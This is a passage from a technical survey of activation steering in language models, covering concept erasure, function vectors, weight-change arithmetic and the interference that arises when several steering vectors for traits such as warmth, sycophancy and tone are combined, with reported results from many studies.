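LEACE measures from the average of all texts, so it moves both groups' averages there instead of moving the happy texts to where the other texts are. In the example with averages of 5 and 2, if half the texts are happy, the happy texts' average falls from 5 to 3.5 and the other texts' average rises from 2 to 3.5.

*Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason not to use erasure for exclusion. Erasing gender can make sense if the aim is for a model to treat men and women alike. But a model that can't distinguish toxic text from harmless text might produce more toxic text. The paper argues this but doesn't test it. The same argument would apply to flattery, since a model might need to recognise flattery to avoid it.

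They then consider an affine operation that alters only the texts with the concept and must give them the same average as the rest. The smallest such change is to subtract the difference of means from every text with the concept. This is a strong argument for subtraction, but only with a gate that can identify which texts have the concept. Subtraction also preserves differences within a group. Happy texts at 4 and 6 move to 1 and 3, while removal with a reference point moves both to 2.

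A second method, MiMiC, matches the spread of the two groups as well as their averages. Along a single direction, it replaces h with μ₀ + (σ₀/σ₁)(h − μ₁), where μ₁ and σ₁ are the average and standard deviation of the group with the concept, and μ₀ and σ₀ are those of the other group. If the texts that aren't happy vary half as much as the happy ones, the happy texts at 4 and 6 move to 1.5 and 2.5. Singh and colleagues report that their methods reduced gender and dialect bias in classifiers and toxicity in generated text.

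Information can remain even when the averages are equal. If happy texts lie at −1 and 1 and all others at zero, both groups average zero, but a non-linear classifier can separate them by distance from zero. A model's later layers are also non-linear, so they could do the same. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that even a linear score can remain informative by AUROC, which measures how often a text from one group scores above a text from the other. For example, if happy texts score −1, −1 and 2 and all others score zero, a happy text scores higher in a third of comparisons, while chance would give half.

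The paper also distinguishes equal averages over a whole dataset from equal averages within each category. Suppose that flattering texts average 1 and plain ones −1 in conversations about weddings, with the signs reversed in conversations about business. If all four kinds are equally common, both overall averages are zero, and LEACE changes nothing. A layer that also uses the topic could still distinguish flattering texts from plain ones.

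### Suppressing concepts in language models

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, brought gated removal into the training of steering vectors. Their method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), learns a vector from pairs of responses to the same instruction, one with a concept and one without it. The training has two goals:

- When the vector is added, the response with the concept should become more likely than the ordinary one.
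- When gated removal deletes the vector's direction, the ordinary response should become more likely than the one with the concept.

An earlier method, BiPO, subtracted the vector in the negative case, on the assumption that adding and subtracting a vector have equal and opposite effects. Wu and colleagues dropped that assumption and cite Widdows as the inspiration for their version.

However, their suppression test subtracted the trained vector instead of using gated removal, so it shows whether training with removal produces a vector that is good to subtract. The concepts, such as "terms related to apple trees", came from the steering benchmark AxBench. The researchers rewrote instructions to encourage each concept, then tried to suppress that concept in the responses. A language model scored each response from 0 to 2 on absence of the concept, following the instruction, and fluency. The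 overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one is low.

In the table below, "standard" means training the vector only to make responses with the concept more likely, and "prompting" means telling the model to avoid the concept.

| Model | Standard | RePS | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 1.211 | 1.205 | 1.397 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.936 | 0.929 | 1.396 |
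| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.154 | 1.100 | 1.447 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 0.862 | 0.834 | 1.431 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.912 | 1.035 | 1.297 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.940 | 1.031 | 1.258 |

RePS closed about 30% of the gap between standard training and prompting on the two larger models, but it had no advantage on the smaller ones. Prompting worked best on every model.

Vectors that were better at adding a concept weren't always better at suppressing it when subtracted. On the first Gemma 2 2B set, RePS raised the score for adding a concept from 0.663 to 0.756 but didn't improve suppression. On Gemma 3 12B, it hardly changed the score for adding (1.230 against 1.219) but improved suppression by 0.123. The removal step in RePS training may explain that improvement, but so may its other differences from standard training, such as its use of response pairs.

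The overall score also doesn't show what kind of "not" the vectors achieved. A response with no trace of the concept (2) but poor scores for fluency and following the instruction (0.8 each) gets an overall score of 1, and so does a response that is perfect on those two measures (2 each) but still contains much of the concept (0.5). The test also can't distinguish an opposite response from a neutral one, though many of the concepts, such as apple trees, have no opposite. Comparing the three interventions directly would require applying subtraction, projection removal and gated removal to the same prompts with the same vector.

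*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a later system that does use a gate while generating text. In its models, each concept makes a known contribution to every token's logit. Subtracting a concept's contribution lowers the logits of tokens it favours but raises those of tokens it disfavours. If the publishing concept contributes 2 to "editor" and −1 to "river", subtracting five times its contribution lowers the logit of "editor" by 10 and raises that of "river" by 5, and unrelated words like "river" can dominate the text. The gated version subtracts only positive contributions. In the paper's publishing example, it still suppressed words related to publishing and left the logits of disfavoured words unchanged. The full method also adds a negative vector to the activations, so it combines gating with ordinary subtraction.

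Gating each token this way solves only half of the problem in the earlier colour example, where subtracting blue's vector twice raised red and lowered green. The gate keeps red's logit at 1, but green's still falls from 0 to −1.6 because green resembles blue. Red ends up 13 times as likely as green, compared with 20 times after ordinary subtraction and 2.7 times if blue were excluded. The gate still penalises the colours most similar to blue, which are the ones people would expect to hear after "not blue".

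## Do function vectors add up to composed tasks?

Function vectors trigger tasks instead of traits, so their effects are easier to grade, since most tasks have a known answer. For example, the capital of the last country in "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France" is Paris. If adding vectors works like joining instructions, then adding the vectors for "take the last item" and "give the capital" should make a model answer "Paris" when given that list.

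### How to extract a function vector

Language models can pick up a task from examples. Given "hot: cold, old: young, big:", a model will often continue with "small", although nobody has told it to write opposites. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the part of the computation that carries this information. Their method has five steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts that demonstrate one task, and average each attention head's output at the last token.
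2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer show a consistent task and the model often fails.
3. On a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
4. Repeat this for every head and many tasks, and keep the heads with the largest average rise.
5. For each task, add up the average outputs of those heads. The sum is the task's function vector.

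In GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, the function vector for every task is built from the outputs of the same 10 of the model's 448 attention heads. Two function vectors therefore differ only in what those heads output.

The researchers then gave GPT-J single words with no examples and added the function vector at layer 9. Average accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, it rose from 8% to 84%. These figures include only questions that the model answers correctly when given ten examples, so they measure how often the vector triggers an ability the model already has.

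The effect depends on the prompt and the model. GPT-J averaged 40% across 20 other prompt layouts. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors also work in Qwen3 models but not yet in Gemma 3, possibly because of how Gemma 3 normalises its activations.

Adding one fixed function vector made GPT-J give the right opposite for 48% of words, so the model can turn a word into its opposite without anyone negating a vector. The vector can't simply shift one word's meaning to another's. If adding v to "big" gave "small", then adding v to "small" would have to give "big" again, so 2v would be zero and v would do nothing. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers a procedure that later layers carry out. This fits their finding that function vectors have almost no effect when added near the end of the model.

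### Composing tasks with a parallelogram

To test composition, Todd and colleagues used tasks on lists of words. "First-Copy" repeats the first item and "First-Capital" gives the capital of the first country. "Last-Copy" and "Last-Capital" do the same for the last item. They built a vector for the fourth task from the other three:

Last-Capital = Last-Copy + First-Capital − First-Copy.

Suppose that each vector is the sum of a part that selects an item and a part that says what to do with it. The right-hand side is then

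(last + copy) + (first + capital) − (first + copy) = last + capital.

Without the subtraction, the sum would also contain "first" and "copy", which conflict with "last" and "capital". The subtraction cancels these shared parts, which is different from logical negation. "Not the first item" would allow any of the other four, while this formula selects the last one. Subtraction works well here because, as with the happy wedding speech, the unwanted part is present in a known amount.

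The formula can also be used to check whether the combined task's vector has a component specific to the combination. Subtracting the composed Last-Capital vector from the true one gives the leftover r from the earlier discussion of "A and B", with selection and transformation as the two features. If r is zero, the four vectors form a parallelogram.

The table gives the share of correct answers on eight tasks, each applied to the last item of a list. "Direct" means a function vector extracted from examples of the combined task itself.

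| Task on the last item | GPT-J, composed | GPT-J, direct | GPT-J, ten examples | Llama 2 70B, composed | Llama 2 70B, direct | Llama 2 70B, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Capitalise the word | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Capitalise the first letter | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Product to company | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
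| Present to past tense | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Singular to plural | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Word to opposite | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| English to French | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.84 |

In GPT-J, the composed vector beat the direct one on seven of the eight tasks and beat a prompt with ten examples on three. In the largest Llama 2, the composed and direct vectors never scored more than 0.08 apart. Both failed on French, so composition doesn't explain that failure. Composition was less reliable in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, where the composed country-to-capital vector scored 0.37 and the direct one 0.73.

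Todd and colleagues suggest that composition works because selecting a word and transforming it are separate steps, which may rely on different mechanisms in the model. All their compositions pair one selection with one transformation, so they don't show what happens when two transformations are applied to the same word.

These pairs also have the advantage that the order of the steps doesn't matter. The capital of the last country in a list is also the last item in the list of capitals. The order does matter for other tasks: adding ten to 5 and then doubling gives 30, while doubling first and then adding ten gives 20. Since a + b = b + a, a plain sum of the two vectors can't specify which order to use.

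Function vectors can also be combined more flexibly, using learned weights. Kang, Wu and Lu (2026), in *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors*, built vectors for analogies such as "nose is to scent as antenna is to what?" They started with function vectors for 118 relations, such as "opposite" or "cause and effect", and improved each one with further training. For each new analogy, they measured how well each relation explained the first pair of words and used the results to weight a sum of all the vectors. Adding this sum improved the models' answers on difficult analogies. Because the weights are recalculated for every analogy, this is not a fixed formula like the one for Last-Capital. The sum also represents one new relation that resembles several old ones, not two tasks performed in sequence.

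### Halfway between two tasks

Averaging two task vectors gives a different result from composing them. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) first mixed examples of several tasks in one prompt. When some examples gave sums in digits and others wrote them out in English, French or Spanish, Llama-3 70B divided its probability among the correct answers in all four forms. In one case it gave 52% to one form and between 11% and 22% to each of the others.

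They then tried to reproduce this with vectors in Llama-3 8B. They used the whole activation at the last token as the task vector and put it in place of the model's own activation, instead of adding it. For two tasks A and B, the replacement was

λ·v_A + (1 − λ)·v_B,

where λ runs from 0 to 1. In one test, the input was a pair of items, A copied the first and B copied the second. In another, the model had to translate a number into German or Italian. As λ changed, probability moved from one task's answer to the other's, and in between both answers had a substantial share.

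These outputs resemble "one or the other" much more than "both". The model divides its probability between an answer to A and an answer to B, but it has to pick one when it generates text. After the first token, it tends to continue with a single task, which Xiong and colleagues call "generation collapse". If the first token belongs to the German word for a number, the rest will usually be German too. In the four-cell test, such outputs would fall under "A only" and "B only", with few or none under "both".

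Averaging the vectors to get "or" also gave more probability to irrelevant outputs than mixed examples did. In the translation test these outputs had a large total share, although the two correct answers usually remained the two most likely. The product rule may contribute to this. Suppose one vector gives 90% to A's answer, 5% to B's and 5% to irrelevant tokens, and the other vector swaps the first two figures. Averaging the distributions would keep irrelevant tokens at 5%. Averaging the two final activations instead multiplies the distributions, takes the square root and rescales the results to total 100%, which raises irrelevant tokens to 10.5%. This calculation is exact only at the last layer, so it is at most a partial explanation.

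Models make a similar mistake without vectors. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) gave models examples of two simple tasks and then a question that required both. The models often performed only one, for instance by replacing words with their opposites without swapping their order. Adding more examples of one task made the models more likely to perform that task alone.

### What a single task vector cannot express

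Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a task vector works like a single example blended from all the examples in the original prompt. This would explain why a function vector can do much worse than ten examples. When GPT-J had to put the last verb in a list into the past tense, it scored 0.18 with the function vector and 0.89 with ten examples.

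It also implies a limit that better extraction of the vector cannot remove. In the simplified transformer that Dong and colleagues analyse, a single example that pairs x₁ with y₁ leads to the prediction (x₁·x)·y₁ for a new input x, so every prediction lies on the line through y₁. Suppose a task must turn x into y and y into x, such as swapping lower-case and capital letters. Both x and y must then lie on that line, so y = c·x for some number c. The same rule multiplies y by c to get back to x, so x = c²·x and c is either 1 or −1. The vector can therefore represent only two such tasks, copying (y = x) and reversing the sign (y = −x).

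They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The last two columns give the accuracy when the same prompt could require either direction.

| Task | Vector, forward only | Vector, backward only | Vector, both directions | Ten examples, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case to capitals | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Present tense to "-ing" form | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
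| Singular to plural | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| English to French | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Words to opposites | – | – | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Copying letters | – | – | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The vectors worked in each single direction, and the ones for copying and opposites also worked in both directions, as predicted. On the other two-way tasks, accuracy fell to roughly half or less. With letters, the model usually produced the right letter but did not reliably use the right case. A two-way task contains a condition (if the letter is lower case, capitalize it, and otherwise make it lower case), and one vector apparently could not encode both branches.

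The proof doesn't transfer directly to real models, though. If it did, a vector also couldn't turn 26 letters into 26 different capitals, because all the predictions would lie on one line. The real model did this with 91% accuracy, so its other layers must contribute more than the theory allows. Dong and colleagues also tried putting a different vector at each example in a short prompt, but accuracy on two-way tasks rose by only one or two points.

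Function vectors show a related limit on negation. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, extracted vectors for two tasks, finding the negating word in a sentence and finding the words it applies to. In "I do not call customer service often", the answers are "not" and "call customer service often". On questions that the models could answer after ten examples, the vectors for finding the negating word reached about 90% accuracy in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B. The vectors for finding the words it applies to reached between 0% and 50%. The second task may be harder partly because its answers can be several words long.

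### How models carry out two steps

Composition can also fail because a vector captures only one of the steps. In *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 15 two-step tasks and found that models tend to handle the steps at different layers. For example, a model asked for the capitalized opposite of "fast" often has "slow" in its middle layers and "Slow" a few layers later.

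They then averaged the activations from prompts for a combined task and put the average into prompts for each step alone. A score of 0 means that this didn't help, and 1 means that it helped as much as examples of that step. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Combined task | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the last item, then give its capital | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| Choose the last item, then give its first letter | 0.29 | 1.01 |
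| Choose the adjective, then give its opposite | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| Give the opposite, then capitalise it | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Give the opposite, then translate it into Spanish | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Give the capital, then write it in lower case | 0.88 | 0.49 |

In every row, the vector represents one step well and the other poorly. This may be why Todd and colleagues' composed vector for Last-Capital beat the direct one in GPT-J. The direct vector may represent "capital" but "last" only weakly. The composed vector gets "last" from Last-Copy, a task that involves little else. This explanation is a guess, because the two studies used different models and extraction methods.

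Models don't always seem to solve a two-step task in two steps. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, compared tasks with the same two-step form. When Llama 3 3B translated the opposite of a word into Spanish, they could read the English opposite from its middle layers. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no sign of the director's name, even when the answer was correct. The model seems to go straight from the film to the year, so adding a vector for "film to director" to one for "person to birth year" might not help, though nobody has tested this directly.

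A model can fail to combine two steps even when it can do each one separately. On questions where Llama 3 could do both steps alone, the smallest version failed the combined task 72% of the time and the largest 39%. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, which writes out intermediate steps, failed 18% of the time, compared with 49% for the non-reasoning GPT-4o. If a model can't combine two steps, we shouldn't expect a vector that triggers its existing abilities to make it do so.

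### Adding and subtracting changes to the weights

Researchers have also done arithmetic on a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) trained a model further on a task and subtracted the original weights from the new ones. They call the difference a task vector, but "weight change" avoids confusion with activation vectors. Adding the weight change to the original model gives the model the skill, and subtracting it should make the model forget that skill.

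Subtraction worked well. Training GPT-2 Large on toxic comments raised its share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting weight change from the original model lowered the share to 0.8% and barely affected how well the model predicted ordinary text. A random change of the same size had no effect. In an image model, subtracting the weight change for each of eight tasks, one at a time, lowered average accuracy on those tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on a control task fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. These scores don't show what replaced the unwanted behaviour.

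The side effects may be small partly because a weight change affects different inputs differently. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, subtracting a change ΔW alters the output by −ΔW·x. If training on toxic comments changed only how the layer responds to insults, ΔW·x would be close to zero for a recipe, and subtracting ΔW would barely change the output. A fixed steering vector would shift the recipe's activations as much as an insult's.

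Adding weight changes also worked. Models with two changes kept 98.9% of the accuracy of separate specialised models, and a model with all eight kept 91.2%. The results show that one model can have several skills. But each test image belonged to only one task, such as recognising car models or handwritten digits, so they don't show whether a model can apply two skills to the same input.

Ilharco and colleagues also used the parallelogram. To classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative without labelled Yelp data, they took the weight change for classifying Amazon reviews, added the one for predicting Yelp text and subtracted the one for predicting Amazon text. In a small T5 model, this raised accuracy from 88.6% to 89.9%, about halfway to the 91.1% achieved by training on labelled Yelp reviews. As in the formula for Last-Capital, the subtraction cancels a shared part, here the style of Amazon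 reviews.

*When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) proves, for simple yes/no classification tasks, that adding weight changes works if the tasks are unrelated or aligned. It also proves that subtracting a weight change works if the task to forget is unrelated to the others or contradicts them. The guarantee for subtraction doesn't cover aligned tasks, where forgetting one could damage the other. A developer who wants to remove flattery but keep kindness may face this problem.

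### Interference that depends on the prompt

Whether two weight changes add up also depends on the prompt. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, predicted the logits of a model with two weight changes by adding the logits of the two single-change models and subtracting those of the original. In probabilities, this is p_a · p_b / p, where p_a and p_b come from the single-change models and p from the original. They measured interference as the distance between the actual next-token distribution and this prediction, divided by the distance between the actual distribution and the original model's.

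In a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, the measure on code prompts was about 0.4% when they paired a code change with a random one, 2.5% for code and mathematics, and 8.5% for code and safety. They then tracked the gap between the last two pairs across different prompts, after scaling all the weight changes to the same length:

| Prompts | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Public code prompts, as written | 6.9 |
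| The same code prompts in the template used for training | 0.3 |
| The same code prompts in a chat template not used for training | 12.5 |
| Public mathematics prompts, as written | 0.4 |

The first three rows have the same models and coding questions and differ only in the text around the questions. Zhu and colleagues had predicted that the chat template would also shrink the gap, but the template nearly doubled it.

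The ratio of 0.3 doesn't mean that the interference disappeared. Zhu and colleagues cite a companion study in which similar training templates made the effects of the single weight changes 11 to 35 times larger. This increases the ratio's denominator, so the ratio shrinks even if the interaction does not. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) also finds that a version of this ratio does not track whether a combined model's performance collapses. Zhu and colleagues found no clear difference between the two pairs on standard coding tests.

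They recommend testing combined models on plain prompts like those users will write, because tests in the training template can hide interference. The same precaution makes sense for function vectors, since even single ones lost accuracy in GPT-J when the prompt layout changed.

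## Does adding two steering vectors produce both behaviours at once?

Function vectors combine best when one selects a word and the other determines what is done with it. Traits such as warmth and honesty aren't separate steps like these, since both have to shape the same sentences. The maze mouse's two vectors did combine, but they steered it in compatible directions. The obvious test in a language model is to add two trait vectors and count the replies that show both traits. Few experiments do this. Most report only a separate average for each trait, which can't show how often both appear in the same reply.

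### Five behaviours in one vector

In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) made an early attempt to steer Llama 2 7B Chat toward five behaviours: agreeableness, opposition to immigration, myopia, wealth-seeking and political sycophancy. They computed each vector from 500 two-answer questions and tested it on about 300 others. For each vector alone, they searched 14 coefficients and eight layers for the setting with the largest effect, excluding any that made more than 5% of answers invalid or made the model choose the same answer more than 95% of the time.

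They then merged the five vectors into one and applied it at layer 15. They tried eight versions, varying whether they summed or averaged the vectors, whether they first multiplied each by its best coefficient, and whether they added or subtracted the result. Only myopia changed substantially in the intended direction. Wealth-seeking hardly changed in any version. Opposition to immigration tended to move in the opposite direction, falling when they added the merged vector and rising when they subtracted it. Some versions made the model give nearly the same answer to every question.

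Dilution explains some of this. The average of five vectors contains only a fifth of each, so its effects should be weaker even if the vectors don't interfere with one another. The reversals are better evidence of interference, because dilution can't reverse a vector's effect.

Adding each vector at a different layer, from 11 to 15, worked better. Myopia and wealth-seeking changed about as much as they did when their vectors were added alone. Agreeableness and opposition to immigration changed less, and more erratically. Sycophancy, which had barely changed with its own vector alone, still didn't change. The model's accuracy at predicting ordinary text and code fell by only a couple of percentage points at coefficients of 1 and −1.

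It isn't obvious why adding the vectors at separate layers should help, because vectors added earlier normally stay in the residual stream. By layer 15 the activation contains all five, much as it does after a single merged addition. Van der Weij and colleagues suggest that spreading the vectors across layers causes less disturbance to the activations for each behaviour.

The experiments tested each behaviour on its own questions, so the results are averages for each behaviour and can't show whether both appear in the same answer. For example, a question that offers a chance of $100 today or a better chance of $200 in a month can test for myopia, but not for views on immigration.

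### How lengths and angles cause interference

Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, measured two sources of interference in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. One is that steering vectors differ in length, so the longest can dominate a sum. At layer 7, the longest of five personality vectors was 2.8 times as long as the shortest. At layers 14 and 21, the ratios were 1.4 and 1.6. Which trait had the longest vector also varied by layer.

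The other source is the angle between vectors. At layer 14, the vectors for concise and expert tones had a cosine similarity of −0.45, so they partly cancelled. The vectors for casual and empathetic tones had a cosine similarity of 0.46, so they reinforced each other.

To see how much this matters, let a and b be vectors of length 1 with cosine ρ. Adding a alone raises the activation's dot product with a by 1, but adding both raises it by

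a · (a + b) = 1 + ρ.

Adding the "concise" and "expert" vectors therefore produces 55% of the usual effect along each vector's direction. Adding "casual" and "empathetic" produces 146%, which risks steering too hard.

If one steering vector is much longer than another, adding both can reverse the shorter one's effect instead of only weakening it. If the "concise" vector is k times as long as the "expert" vector, adding both changes the activation's component along "expert" by 1 − 0.45k, measured in lengths of the "expert" vector. This change is negative when k is above about 2.2, so adding both vectors then makes the activation less "expert" than adding neither. This could explain some of the reversals in the five-behaviour experiment, although that study didn't report the angles between its vectors.

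Rescaling all the vectors to the same length removes the first problem but not the second. A developer could compensate for the angle by multiplying both vectors by 1/(1 + ρ), which is about 1.8 for "concise" and "expert". The sum would then have a length of 1.9, compared with 1.4 for the sum of two perpendicular vectors with the same effect, so it would disturb the rest of the activation more. With more traits, the right coefficient for each vector depends on its angles to all the others.

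Choosing another layer doesn't avoid the problem either. Ghasemi and colleagues found that the vectors for the same two tones could be nearly perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another.

### Rotating activations instead of adding to them

ORBIT replaces the sum with a single rotation. Before steering, it computes two directions for each trait. One is the difference of means, and the other is the main direction in which individual pairs of examples depart from that average. Together, the directions for all the traits span a shared subspace. It contains every direction that belongs to any of the traits, so it is closer to a geometric "or" than to the "and" that conceptors define. For each new token, the method has four steps:

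1. Take the activation's dot product with each trait's vector, rescaled to length 1. If the result is negative, its size becomes the trait's weight. Otherwise the weight is zero.
2. Multiply the rescaled vectors by their weights, add them up and scale the sum to length 1. This is the target direction.
3. Split the activation into a part inside the shared subspace and a part outside it.
4. Turn the inside part until it points in the target direction, keep its length the same, and add back the outside part.

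For example, suppose two traits have perpendicular vectors and the inside part is (−3, −4). The weights are 3 and 4, the target direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the result is (3, 4). Both components change from negative to positive, and the activation's length stays the same.

The first step is a gate, which leaves an activation alone if it already scores above zero on every trait. This works only if zero is the boundary between having a trait and lacking it, which isn't guaranteed. The gate can also lead to a trait being erased when only the other is missing. If the inside part is (3, −4), only the second trait has a weight, so the target is (0, 1) and the result is (0, 5), which makes the second trait strong but removes the first. The paper's description allows for rotating only within the missing trait's own plane, which would avoid this, but its pseudocode rotates the whole inside part.

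Ghasemi and colleagues tested five tones and five personality traits (deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy) in three models. GPT-4o mini scored each reply from 0 to 10 on every trait they were steering toward. This table gives the average rise per trait over the unsteered Llama 3.2 3B:

| Traits steered at once | Tones, added vectors | Tones, ORBIT | Personality, added vectors | Personality, ORBIT |
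|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | 2.31 | 1.26 | 2.56 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 2.27 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 1.83 |

When vectors were added, the effect on each trait shrank as the number of traits grew, as expected if the vectors interfere with each other. With ORBIT, the effect shrank much less for the personality traits but nearly as much for the tones. Some of the decline for tones probably comes from how they were scored. Unsteered replies averaged 3.80 when GPT-4o mini scored one tone at a time and 5.22 when it scored three at a time, although both sets of tests covered all five tones equally.

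The study's "joint success rate" is the average fraction of target traits that improved, not the share of replies in which all of them did. The study could have reported that share, because GPT-4o mini scored all the target traits in the same reply. If the average for pairs is f, the share of replies in which both traits improved is between 2f − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and f. For pairs of personality traits in Llama 3.2 3B, the paper's table gives 81% for ORBIT and 42% for added vectors, so both traits improved in 62–81% of replies with ORBIT and in at most 42% with added vectors. However, the paper's text gives 57% and 32% for the same test, which would make the two ranges overlap. A trait also counts as improved even if its score only rises from 1 to 2 out of 10.

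ORBIT worked better for some pairs of traits than others. Steering toward empathy and sycophancy together raised the average empathy score from 6.75 to 8.75 and the average sycophancy score from 1.94 to 3.44. Rotating toward each trait separately and combining the results raised empathy a little and left sycophancy at about 2. ORBIT's gains were smaller for "concise" and "expert", two styles that are hard to combine in writing and whose vectors oppose each other. The "concise" score rose from 5.75 to 6.38, and the "expert" score from 7.50 to 7.69.

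The method can also express "A but not B" by reversing the sign of one vector. Steering toward a casual tone and away from an expert one raised the casual score from 1.50 to 8.19 and lowered the expert score from 7.31 to 1.41. Coherence fell from 95 to 84 out of 100. This is an easy case because casual writing tends to sound less expert anyway.

It is hard to say how much of ORBIT's advantage comes from the shared subspace. The method acts at two points in every layer, while the added vectors acted at only one layer, and Ghasemi and colleagues think this sustained steering explains its success with traits like deception. An optional last step adds a multiple of the steering vectors after the rotation. Without this step, the average score for pairs of personality traits in Qwen 2.5 7B was 2.43, compared with 3.51 with the step at its standard strength. The unsteered score was about 1.7, so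 more than half of the improvement came from adding the vectors.

### Setting traits instead of pushing them

The problem is worst for traits whose vectors point in nearly the same direction. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the vectors for seeking power and for coordinating with other AIs have a cosine similarity of 0.87. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, October 2026) deals with such traits by setting each one to a chosen level instead of shifting it by a fixed amount.

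For one trait, this means moving every activation to the same position along the steering vector. The formula is the same as for projection removal with a reference point, but the reference point is now the desired level of the trait. With two traits, setting the second can move the first off its target. Suppose the vectors are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and we want a component of 1 along each, starting from (0, 0). Setting the first gives (1, 0). Setting the second gives (1.24, 0.32), which has the right component along the second vector but too much along the first. In the opposite order, the second trait ends up too strong.

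Their solution is to describe the activation in different coordinates:

1. For each trait, find the range of coefficients over which the model's score for the trait rises steadily.
2. Write the activation as z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ plus a remainder, where u₁ and u₂ are the steering vectors at length 1 and the remainder is perpendicular to both.
3. Rescale z₁ and z₂ so that −1 and 1 correspond to the ends of each trait's range.
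4. Replace them with the desired values.
5. Convert back to an ordinary activation, keeping the remainder unchanged.

Changing z₁ now leaves z₂ unchanged, so the order no longer matters. Ogasawara and colleagues call this orthogonalisation because the two vectors are perpendicular axes in the new coordinates. But the coordinates alone can't prevent interference, because raising z₁ by some amount just adds that multiple of u₁ to the activation, as ordinary steering does. Setting z₁ to a target is different because activations that already have the trait move less than those that lack it.

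Each trait's score was the gap between the logits of two answers, one showing the trait and one not. In ten tests on related traits, when the second trait's strength changed, the first trait's score varied with an average standard deviation of 1.51 for added vectors and 0.83 for the new method. The new method also gave more control over the first trait. With the second trait at its high setting, raising the first trait's setting from −1 to 1 changed its score by 3.5, compared with 1.8 for added vectors.

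Most of this extra control came from setting the traits rather than from the new coordinates. Setting the traits one after the other gave a change of 3.0. The new coordinates mainly spread the interference equally between the traits. When the traits were set one after the other, the strength of one trait shifted the other's score by 0.98 if the other was set first and by 0.36 if it was set last.

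The advantage was smaller or reversed in other tests. When GPT-5 mini scored written answers from 0 to 10, again with the second trait high, the new method changed the first trait by 3.3 points, compared with 2.8 for added vectors. Setting the traits one after the other had almost no effect on written answers, although it had strong results on multiple-choice questions. In Qwen3 8B, the new method gave more control than added vectors when the second trait was low (0.69 against 0.54) but less when it was high (0.38 against 0.62).

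The paper's main example is close to the request for a model that is kind but not flattering. A therapy chatbot should be warm without being sycophantic. The table gives the percentage of two-answer questions on which Llama 2 preferred the answer with the trait:

| Steering | Sycophantic | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Subtract sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Add warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
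| Subtract sycophancy and add warmth | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Set both traits in the new coordinates | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Subtracting the sycophancy vector removed more than half of the warmth, and adding the warmth vector recovered very little of it. Even the best method left the model less warm than it had been without steering. When Ogasawara and colleagues plotted their examples, the region for warm but unsycophantic answers was nearly empty. They think the model's representations of the two traits overlap in ways that no change of coordinates can undo.

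They also tried adding the vectors within the new coordinates instead of setting the traits. By the algebra above, this should match ordinary addition if the coefficients are the same, but it gave a warmth of 42% instead of 30%. The published formulas don't explain the difference.

Each of these figures is an average for one trait. The warmth and sycophancy questions come from separate sets, so no single answer could show that the model was both warm and unsycophantic.

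### Where adding vectors works better

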